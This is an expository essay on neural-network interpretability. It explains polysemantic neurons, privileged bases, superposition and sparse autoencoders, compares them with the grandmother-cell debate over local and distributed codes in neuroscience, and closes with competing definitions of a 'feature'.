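# Features, Polysemantic Neurons and Privileged Bases in Neural Networks

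## Neurons, directions and bases

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. Training sets the function's constants, called weights, by automatically adjusting them in small steps over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, so nobody knows in advance what they compute. Interpretability researchers try to find out. In the mechanistic branch of the field, they split the network into parts, work out what each part does and trace how the parts affect one another.

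That plan first needs a list of parts. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single number that the network computes on the way from input to output, and some neurons make very good parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons that fire for curves at a particular angle and others that fire for dogs' heads. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it does not seem to track some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a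 browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret when one feeds another. Olah and colleagues point out that if each has five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. The network may really mix these meanings together, or it may represent them separately in a way that looking at single neurons doesn't reveal. Understanding the difference takes a little geometry.

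### Activation vectors and layers

A network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produce one activation vector per token at every layer. A list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three gives a point in a room. A list of 512 numbers gives a point in a space we can't picture, but lengths and angles obey the same rules there, so two-dimensional drawings are still useful.

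The layers that matter most here are MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"; some authors write "feed-forward network"). For each of its neurons, an MLP layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. It then passes each sum, separately, through an activation function. The simplest common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Finally, each neuron has a list of outgoing weights; the layer scales that list by the neuron's value and adds up the results over all neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole operation in one line:

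MLP(x) = g(x W₁) W₂

Here x is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are the tables of incoming and outgoing weights, and g is the activation function. They use the word "neuron" only for a direct output of g, and call the entries of any other vector "units" or "dimensions". This convention is good because applying g distinguishes an MLP neuron from an arbitrary number in the network.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate MLP layers with attention layers, which move information from one token to another. Both kinds take their input from a running vector called the residual stream and add their output back into it. In simplified form, one block of the network updates the stream r to

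r′ = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an equation of this kind but notes that real blocks also normalise their inputs and sometimes use more elaborate MLPs. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers have added. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a network of 50 such layers, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream, and another 100 per dimension will read from it in later layers.

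### Directions, axes and rotations

A direction is an arrow of length one in activation space. The dot product measures how far an activation vector extends along a direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the activation vector (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is the direction's value on that input. The dot product of two directions equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

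The weighted sum at the start of an MLP neuron is a dot product between the residual stream and the neuron's incoming weights. Each neuron in effect measures the stream along one direction, up to a scale factor, and then applies the activation function. Directions are therefore part of the network's own computation, regardless of how researchers use them.

A neuron's axis is also a direction. In a layer with two neurons, the value of the first is the dot product of the activation vector with (1, 0), and the value of the second is the dot product with (0, 1). These axes form the native basis, the one in which the computer stores the numbers. A basis is any set of directions that can be combined to build every vector in the space in exactly one way, and there are infinitely many of them. Rotating the axes preserves all distances and angles but changes what every coordinate measures. If we turn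 both axes by 45 degrees, the point (3, 4) gets the coordinates (4.95, 0.71). It is still 5 units from the origin, but its first coordinate is now the sum of the two neurons' values divided by 1.41, instead of the value of the first neuron.

Whether a layer's native axes are worth examining depends on what the network does with the vector. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the axes of an MLP layer differ from rotated ones, and researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such coordinate-wise operation, and Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. However, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that in practice a privileged basis emerges there anyway.

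### Two features at 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations represent whether an image shows a cat's face and whether it shows the front of a car. We can call each of these a feature, though the meaning of that word is disputed. Suppose the cat feature lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the car feature along (0.71, −0.71). The two directions are orthogonal, and each is at 45 degrees to the axes.

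An image of a cat gives the activation vector (0.71, 0.71), and an image of a car gives (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features. The first has exactly the same value in the two cases, so someone who watched it alone would conclude that it detects cats and cars and would have no way to tell which is present. An image with both gives (1.41, 0), and now the second neuron is silent although both of the things it responds to are there. (A neuron that has passed through a ReLU cannot go below zero, so in a real layer the −0.71 would have to be a drop from some positive resting level. The geometry stays the same.)

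Dot products recover both features exactly from this layer, at any strength and in any combination. For the image with both a cat and a car, the dot product with the cat direction is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, and the dot product with the car direction is also 1. The layer has two dimensions for two features, so they aren't crowded, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own coordinate.

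A neuron like either of these is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. A unit with a single meaning is monosemantic, which in this example means that only one of the two features changes the unit's value. Applying this criterion requires a list of the features. Nobody has that list for a real network, so anyone who claims that a unit is monosemantic has to state how they decided.

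### Three features in two dimensions

Now add a third feature, say the presence of a dog, without adding a neuron. Three directions in a plane cannot all be orthogonal. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so when one feature is present at full strength, the dot products with the other two directions are −0.5 instead of 0. This unwanted value is called interference. The harm it does depends on the next computation. For example, a later neuron might take the dot product with one of the three directions and pass the result through a ReLU, as MLP neurons do.

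| Features present | Activation vector | Values along A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes all the interference, so the output is exactly right. With two present, each appears at half its strength. With all three present, the arrows cancel, and the layer cannot distinguish this input from one with no features.

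The triangle arrangement works well only if the features seldom occur together. Suppose the features occur independently. If each appears in 1% of images, about 99% of the images that contain any of them contain only one, and the layer handles those without error. If each appears in half of all images, 57% of the non-empty images contain two or three, which is too many for the arrangement to be useful. The layer could instead give two of the features orthogonal directions and ignore the third, always filling in its average value. For features that are simply present or absent, the triangle gives a lower squared error than this alternative whenever each feature appears in fewer than a third of the inputs.

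This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. The word already appears in *Zoom In*, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard treatment and gives a formal test. The test uses a square table of the dot products among the feature directions. A representation is in superposition when this table has no inverse, which means that different combinations of features can produce the same activation vector. For the triangle, the table has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Each row adds up to zero, so the table has no inverse, and "all three" and "none" produce the same vector, as shown above. For the cat and car directions in the previous example, the table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so it has an inverse and there is no superposition.

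Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature's readout picks up 0.31 of its neighbour's value. A ReLU alone does not remove this positive interference, and in this regime the networks learn to subtract a small constant first. The ReLU is essential because in a purely linear model all interference counts as error, and representing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

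Two-dimensional examples also understate how many features a layer could hold. A space of n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore in principle hold far more features than it has neurons, with only slight interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to full-size networks.

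Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, since three features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only two, however the axes are rotated. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. The cat and car neurons were polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that in real networks, too, polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause. Superposition can equally occur in the residual stream, which is not made of neurons and whose axes have no special status.

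### Searching for the directions

In both examples the feature directions were given, but in a trained network they have to be found. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), where E is a table of weights and b and c are lists of constants. Its decoder rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where the directions d₁ to dₙ are called the dictionary. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ. The penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so each activation vector becomes a sum of a few dictionary entries. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors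 from an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions, and they studied one of 4,096 in detail. SAEs have since been applied to much larger models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's GemmaScope 2 as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters.

Opinions differ on how much this settles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the current consensus as being that interpretation must move beyond neurons to an underlying sparse set of features in which the model computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), however, lists how to decompose a network as an open question, and raises the question of whether sparsity is the right proxy for interpretability.

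To judge between them, we would need to know what a feature is, and whether a dictionary entry counts as one just because an SAE produced it. We would also need to know how often neurons respond to unrelated things, by what measure, and whether crowding or something else is responsible. Another question is whether the axes of the residual stream mean anything. Two researchers who fit dictionaries to the same activations might find different directions, and it is then unclear which set, if either, is a property of the network. Some directions may affect the computation without corresponding to anything people have a word for. And if a unit's meaning depends on who describes it and how finely, "one unit, one meaning" may not be a coherent goal.

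## Local and distributed codes in brains and early network models

Decades before anyone looked for cat neurons in InceptionV1, neuroscientists and psychologists were arguing about whether one unit can have one meaning, both in brains and in small network models of memory and reading. Both sides agreed that some neurons respond to very few things, but they disagreed about what this implied.

### Three ways to use 100 units

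A set of 100 units, each either on or off, can represent items such as faces or words with a local or a distributed code. In a local code (psychologists often write "localist"), each item has its own unit. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern over several units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of several items. A distributed code is sparse if few units are on at once and dense if many are. With exactly five units on, there are 100!/(5! × 95!) = 75,287,520 possible patterns. With any number of units on, there are 2¹⁰⁰, and a typical pattern has about half its units on.

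| | Local | Five units on | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 100 | about 75 million | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Share of patterns that use a given unit | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Active units that two random patterns share, on average | 0 | 0.25 | 25 |

Capacity favours the dense code enormously, but a network usually needs to do more than tell one pattern from another. Suppose it has 1,000 items with random patterns and must hold five of them in mind together, so that a unit is on if any of the five uses it. In the five-unit code about 23 units are then on, and on average only 0.4 of the remaining 995 items fit entirely inside that set and so wrongly seem to be present. In the dense code about 97 units are on, and around 200 other items fit. A local code never makes this mistake, though it has no room for 1,000 items in the first place. Psychologists call this ambiguity the superposition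 catastrophe and cite Christoph von der Malsburg (1986) for it. (In this older usage, superposition only means that several patterns are active at the same time.)

Overlap also causes trouble during learning. If many items share a unit, changing its connections for one item disturbs the others, and networks with dense codes can lose old memories quickly when they learn new ones fast. David Marr suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in forming memories, uses sparse codes to avoid this, according to *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015). But overlap has benefits too. *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* (Vankov and Bowers, 2017) lists the usual ones: similar items get similar patterns, so what a network learns about one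 carries over to others like it, and damage to a few units makes everything slightly worse instead of deleting one item.

Codes also differ in how easily a later unit can read them. The unit needs only one connection to read a local code. To read the five-unit code, it needs five connections of weight 1 and a threshold between 4 and 5, so it computes a dot product and compares the result with the threshold. *Invariant visual object recognition*, a review of models of vision, describes neurons in the visual areas of the temporal lobe as using a sparse distributed code that a dot product can decode. This matters for biology because the regions that receive these neurons' output contain networks suited to that kind of readout. In a dense code, a dot product can still pick out a single pattern, but it fails for many ways of grouping patterns, as an example below shows.

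When the five-unit code represents 1,000 items, each unit is active for about 50 of them. The unit is quite selective, since it stays silent for 95% of items, but its activity alone leaves about 50 candidates. Only the five units together identify the item. A unit can therefore be selective without standing for one thing on its own, and much of the debate about the brain concerns how to tell whether a selective neuron does.

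### From grandmother cells to Jennifer Aniston

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in 1967 that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each of which responds to one familiar perception, such as a particular face. The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a fictitious surgeon, Dr Akakhievitch, removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother. As Discover (2009) retells it, the patient still remembers the blintzes he used to eat but stares blankly when the surgeon asks who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The patient in Lettvin's story had several thousand mother cells, so no single neuron was irreplaceable.

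Horace Barlow's "neuron doctrine" of 1972 was more moderate and more influential. He proposed that each high-level neuron corresponds to something about as complex as what a word names, and that a percept consists of a small number of these neurons firing together. In this sparse code, individual neurons are interpretable, but a scene is represented by several of them rather than by one.

For a long time the evidence came mainly from monkeys. In 1969 Charles Gross and his colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's temporal lobe that responded selectively to images of hands, and Gross later recalled being nervous about calling it a "hand cell". Recordings from people are rarer because nobody implants electrodes in a human brain just to look for such cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight epilepsy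 patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In a morning session they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Later they showed three to eight different views of each person, building, animal or object that had made any unit respond. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each.

They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were combined signals from several neurons that they could not separate. A unit counted as responsive if a picture raised its firing more than five standard deviations above its resting level, with at least two spikes. Of these units, 132 were responsive, and on average each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. To find units that tracked a person or object across different views, the researchers tested how well a unit's firing separated the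 pictures of that subject from all the others, and compared the result with those for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. In 51 units, firing separated the subject's pictures better than it separated any of the random sets.

One unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other images of Catwoman. In a third case, a recording site responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient took both buildings for the Sydney Opera House, so an observer who labelled the site from the pictures alone would have wrongly given it two meanings.

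Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found one cell per person. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The recordings tested only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. And if a cell responded only to Jennifer Aniston, finding it in a half-hour session with fewer than a hundred pictures would have been very lucky. In a 2008 follow-up, several of the same researchers estimated that a familiar item activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus, or around 2 million neurons per item. They estimated that each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 different objects.

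Such a cell would still look as if it had one meaning, because a recording session tests only a small sample of the things a person knows. If the cell responds to one in 200 of those things and we show 94 chosen at random, it has a 62% chance of responding to none of them, a 29% chance of responding to exactly one and an 8% chance of responding to two or more. So among such cells that respond at all, almost four in five will respond to only one thing, although all of them would respond to many more if the session went on.

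Later recordings include many cases of a neuron responding to two things, often related ones. *A theory of the brain* cites a neuron that fired to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmark, and another that fired to a spider and a snake. *An extension of the localist representation theory* mentions one that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. Both works cite such cells as evidence for local codes. The tower neuron can be described as a cell for two towers or for one category, famous towers, and the recording supports both descriptions equally.

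### Patterns over populations

The rival tradition treats groups of neurons as the units of meaning. Donald Hebb argued in 1949 that neurons that repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections and form an "assembly", and that thinking of something is the activity of its assembly. One neuron can belong to many assemblies.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the idea its standard form for artificial networks in their 1986 chapter "Distributed Representations". They define a local representation as one that uses a single computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. Vankov and Bowers describe one of the chapter's demonstrations, a network with 20 hidden units that learned to map 20 three-letter words to 20 arbitrary meanings, each a random pattern over 30 output units.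 Although there were enough hidden units for each word to have its own, the network spread the words across units, so removing one unit tended to cause slightly more errors on several words instead of losing one word entirely.

Paul Smolensky, another member of this group, argued that concepts correspond to patterns of activity, while individual units sit at a finer, "subconceptual" level that everyday words may not describe. He also showed how patterns can represent structure. To represent John as the agent of a sentence, his method multiplies every number in the pattern for "John" by every number in the pattern for "agent" and stores the products in a grid of units. Grids for several such pairs can be added together, and if the role patterns are orthogonal, taking the dot product of the combined grid with one role pattern recovers the pattern paired with it. The grid can require many more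 units than the original patterns, since two ten-unit patterns need 100 units to store their products.

Work on the prefrontal cortex drew attention to another use for units that respond to a *product* of two things. Neurons there often respond to odd combinations of task, object and timing, which researchers long treated as an inconvenience. Rigotti and colleagues argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013) that these combinations are useful. Suppose an animal sees object 0 or object 1 under task 0 or task 1, and should press a lever when the two numbers differ. If one neuron encodes the object x and another the task y, the four situations are the corners of a square: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A readout that computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold cannot solve this task. For any weights, the sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same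 total as the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two cannot both be above the threshold while the last two are both below it.

Adding more neurons that each respond to x, to y or to a weighted sum of the two does not help, because the four points stay in the same plane. Adding a neuron that fires only when x and y are both 1 does help. Its value is xy, and the sum x + y − 2xy is 1 when the numbers differ and 0 when they match. The four points now span three dimensions, so a threshold on a weighted sum can sort them into two groups in all 16 possible ways instead of 14. Mixed selectivity raises dimensionality in this sense, but only if the mixing is nonlinear. The cat and car neurons in the earlier example only add and subtract two features, so they do not raise it.

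Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The activity had close to the largest number of dimensions that the experimental conditions allowed, and this number fell on trials where the animals made mistakes. This is only a correlation, but the argument predicts it. High dimensionality also has a drawback. The response to (1, 1) no longer follows from the other three responses, so a rule learned on three of the situations need not carry over to the fourth. The argument concerns the number of dimensions, which does not change under rotation, so a separate test on brain recordings is needed to determine whether neurons' own axes are special.

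### What would count as a grandmother cell?

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, renewed the argument for local codes in 2009 in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*. He challenged parallel distributed processing (PDP), the school of modelling that grew out of Hinton's chapter and the volumes around it. PDP modellers often recommended their networks as more brain-like than models with one unit per word. Bowers argued that some neurons in cortex and hippocampus are highly selective for familiar things, that PDP requires units that each respond to many unrelated things, and that the neuroscience therefore fits local models better. Plaut and McClelland (2010) objected to nearly every step of this argument in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*.

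Bowers counted a unit as local if it *codes for* one thing, even if it also *responds* to others. He needed this distinction because local units do respond to more than one thing. In an early model of reading by McClelland and Rumelhart, with one unit per word, the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue". Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They think it makes most sense as a claim about where a network stores its knowledge. If the unit for "time" is removed from the reading model, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, because all the relevant connections ran through that unit. But on this interpretation, recordings of activity are the wrong evidence, because knowledge stored in one place can still produce activity across many units. This seems right, and it means that selective firing alone cannot establish that a unit codes for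 one thing.

They add that a code is local only relative to a list of entities. The same reading model has a layer with one unit for each letter in each position. That layer is local for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several units and each unit is active for many words.

Plaut and McClelland point to a well-known study in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27. The obvious local explanation is that the other 849 neurons code for faces that weren't shown, but the selective neuron might equally have responded to some of those faces. No experiment can test a neuron on everything, so experiments can only estimate how sparse the responses are. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the 2008 estimate might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland answer that the estimate is based on the share of *distinct* stimuli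 to which a neuron responds, which is at least 0.2%. If those stimuli all counted as one thing, a person could know at most 1/0.002 = 500 things.

They also deny that PDP predicts dense, uninterpretable units. They aim to discover representations by training networks rather than specify them in advance. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs tend to produce denser activity, while tasks such as recognising faces or words tend to produce sparser activity. They distinguish *sparsity*, the share of units that something activates, from *perplexity*, how unrelated the things that activate a unit are. A code can be sparse and still have high perplexity. For example, one neuron in a rat's hippocampus can mark completely different places in two very similar environments. The distinction is useful, but the defence makes PDP harder to test. If PDP is compatible with any mixture of sparsity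 and perplexity, single-neuron recordings can't count against it or provide much support for it.

Their last argument is that a local theory cannot easily explain how Bowers recognises this morning's slice of toast, which he has presumably never seen before and so cannot have a dedicated cell for. One option is a unit for the class "toast". But there are many kinds of bread and many ways to toast and spread them, so however finely the theory divides the class into units, some distinction that matters on some occasion will fall within a single unit. The other option is a unit for every slice ever eaten. Recognising a new slice then draws on all of those units together, which makes the account distributed. In a distributed code, two kinds of toast can have patterns that overlap as much as experience requires.

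Bowers partly answers this in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. He insists that the theory concerns only how the brain codes *familiar* items, and quotes his own 2009 paper to show that it always did. A later article, Bowers, Martin and Gale's *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, makes a similar complaint about the experiments used to reject the theory. The restriction to familiar items removes the problem of individual slices of toast, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide the class of toast, which is itself very familiar. Words are an easier case for local codes because a language supplies an agreed list of them.

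*Grandmother cells* (2016) accepts that a brain may contain cells that fire only for one's grandmother, but argues that they have little or no effect on recognising her. One supporting analysis found that removing a network's category-specific units left its ability to categorise intact. Defenders of local codes expect several copies of each cell, so losing some need not impair recognition, and an experimenter would have to remove every copy to test whether the cells matter.

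### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers responded more constructively by showing that PDP networks sometimes learn local codes by themselves. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), he and his colleagues trained a network to hold several words active at once. It learned units for single letters and single words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words. Their explanation is that dedicated units avoid the superposition catastrophe, in which blended patterns are ambiguous.

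Bowers and colleagues followed this up with a network of 200 hidden units that had to repeat lists of up to nine made-up words in order. Each word combined one of ten initial consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants, for 1,000 possible words. They trained one copy on 30 of these words and another on 300, and trained other copies on the same vocabularies one word at a time. Then they recorded every hidden unit's response to all 1,000 words. They scored a unit's selectivity for a letter as its lowest activation on any word with the letter minus its highest activation on any word without it. A perfect letter detector scores 1.

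Selective units appeared only in the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary, where 14 of the 30 letters had a unit with a score of at least 0.5. Five repetitions of all the simulations gave the same contrast. The large-vocabulary network could also repeat words that were not in its training lists, while the network trained on lists from 30 words did this very poorly. Bowers and colleagues think that with 30 words the network can resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the most likely familiar words, which doesn't help with new words, and that guessing stops working with 300 words. If so, the usual view that generalisation depends on distributed codes is at least incomplete.

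They then removed the selective units one at a time. On average, the network failed on a quarter of the words containing the corresponding letter and almost none of the other words. But a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. The most selective unit scored 0.99 for the letter "i", and removing it did no harm, while removing another "i" unit, which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on every word with that letter. In the first case, another unit for the same letter might have compensated, but removing the only selective unit for "x", which scored 0.86, did no harm either.

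By Plaut and McClelland's definition, these units are local for letters and distributed for words. One unit, for example, responds to "k", which appears in 100 of the 1,000 words, so its activity identifies the letter but not the word.

Networks also do not always learn local codes when overlapping codes should be harmful. Vankov and Bowers tested this with tasks in which similar inputs need unrelated outputs. With random input patterns, they found no local units under any of 36 combinations of input density, network size and training set size, even after they lowered the selectivity criterion from 0.5 to 0.3. Grouping the random patterns into categories made no difference. Local units did appear when the inputs were photographs of faces and the network had to assign many photographs to one output. Vankov and Bowers say that they do not yet understand well the exact conditions under which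 networks learn local codes.

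## Three definitions of a feature

Plaut and McClelland complained that Bowers never defined "codes for". Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with the word "feature". Someone who reports that a vision network has a curve feature may mean that the network responds to curves in photographs, or may mean a particular neuron or direction inside the network that responds to them.

### The property and its carrier

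Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that philosophers distinguish a representation's *content* from its *vehicle*. The content is what an internal state represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. The vehicle is that state itself, such as a neuron's activity or the value along some other direction. Vehicles act on one another to produce the output, and their contents explain why this causal process suits the task.

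In the two-neuron layer described earlier, "cat" and "car" are contents, and the two directions at 45 degrees are their vehicles. A polysemantic neuron is then a single candidate vehicle with several unrelated contents. Researchers can ask about a language model's contents, such as whether it represents causes and effects in the world or only which words tend to occur together. They can also ask about its vehicles, such as whether it represents those contents with single neurons or other directions. Answering one question does little to answer the other.

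Philosophers also call an internal state a representation only if its function is to carry information about something and so guide behaviour. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation vector a representation, whether or not anything downstream uses it. Much of the disagreement about features is about whether to require this function.

### What *Toy Models* considered

*Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions of a feature, all based on its content. One counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad, because the two neurons in the earlier example compute "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which are both functions of the input. Under this definition, each of those neurons has one feature, and no neuron in any network could be polysemantic.

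Another possible definition restricts features to properties that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may rely on chemical structures that nobody understands yet, and it would be odd not to call these features.

"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively adopts a third definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in many vision networks. "Cat plus car" presumably doesn't, because a large enough network would represent cats and cars with separate neurons.

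Elhage and colleagues admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply. To tell whether a property is a feature of a network, we would have to know how a larger network, perhaps one that nobody has trained, would represent it. It's also unclear how large that network must be. If a bigger network had one neuron for tabby cats and another for Siamese cats, but none for cats in general, "cat" might no longer count as a feature.

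Elhage and colleagues avoid the difficulty of defining a feature by choosing the features in advance. They treat the inputs to their small networks as the neurons of an imaginary larger one, and set each input to zero with a chosen probability and otherwise to a random value between 0 and 1. Real networks have no known list of features, so researchers mostly work with one of three other definitions.

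### Concepts, codes and computations

Under the *concept definition*, a feature is whatever inside the network corresponds to a given human concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it more carefully as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface, that predicts the presence of a concept and also affects behaviour related to it. The survey allows for concepts that people have no words for, but it reserves "feature" for the counterparts of interpretable ones. Researchers who use this definition choose a concept, collect examples with and without it, and search for a component that matches. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts this with reverse engineering, which first splits the network into parts and then works out what they do. Labelled examples make the search easy to check, but it can only find concepts that somebody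 thought to look for.

The *sparse-code definition* describes features in terms of activations, without reference to people or meanings. A feature is an entry in a dictionary, such as an SAE's, from which we can rebuild each activation vector, with small error, as a weighted sum of a few entries. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant current usage, alongside older ones in which a feature is a neuron or any direction that tracks some property. Which features we get depends on the set of inputs, the dictionary size and the permitted error, and whether those choices ever single out one correct code is a separate question. Some people who use this definition claim only that the sum is a convenient summary of the activations. Others make a stronger claim, which *Toy Models* calls a linear representation, that the network builds its activation vectors by adding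 up such directions, so that an SAE estimates something that was already there.

Under the *computational definition*, a feature is a unit that the network itself computes with. We identify it by its causal role, which is what it responds to, what operation it performs and what later steps do with the result. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar usage, in which features are the nodes of a circuit, a subnetwork that researchers have shown to cause some behaviour.

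Showing that a unit matters is much easier than showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role, using zebra finches as an example. Briefly silencing one song-related brain region disrupts singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the birds recover their song. The brief silencing had disturbed downstream regions, so its effect was poor evidence of what the silenced region did. To establish a role, researchers have to propose a specific operation and predict which quantities an intervention will change, where and when, and which it will leave unchanged.

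Joshi and colleagues avoid choosing by calling any subspace of a representation a feature and treating whether it is meaningful as a separate empirical question. This usage is consistent, but every layer with more than one dimension has infinitely many subspaces, so it makes no sense to ask how many features a network has.

### A property that nothing uses

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activation vectors. According to Joshi and colleagues, a linear probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, predicts parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy. This accuracy alone doesn't show that BERT uses parts of speech, because a probe can memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave words random labels, trained similar probes to predict them and also got high accuracy.

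Even when the information is in the activations, the network may not need it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) in which models encoded linguistic properties that were useless for the task they had learned. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that probes rely on and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of the size of this effect.

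The cat and car layer shows that a property can be perfectly readable but unused. Suppose every outgoing weight from the second neuron is zero. We can still determine exactly whether there is a cat from the dot product with the cat direction. But the rest of the network receives only the first neuron's value, which is the same for a cat as for a car, so replacing the cat's activation vector with the car's doesn't change the output.

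On the concept definition, "cat" is a feature of this layer if predicting the concept is enough, but not if the feature must also affect behaviour. An SAE would probably find it either way, because its training doesn't depend on what later layers do. When cats and cars seldom appear together, the cat and car directions describe each non-empty image with one coefficient of 1, while the neurons' own axes need two coefficients with a total size of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the cat and car directions.

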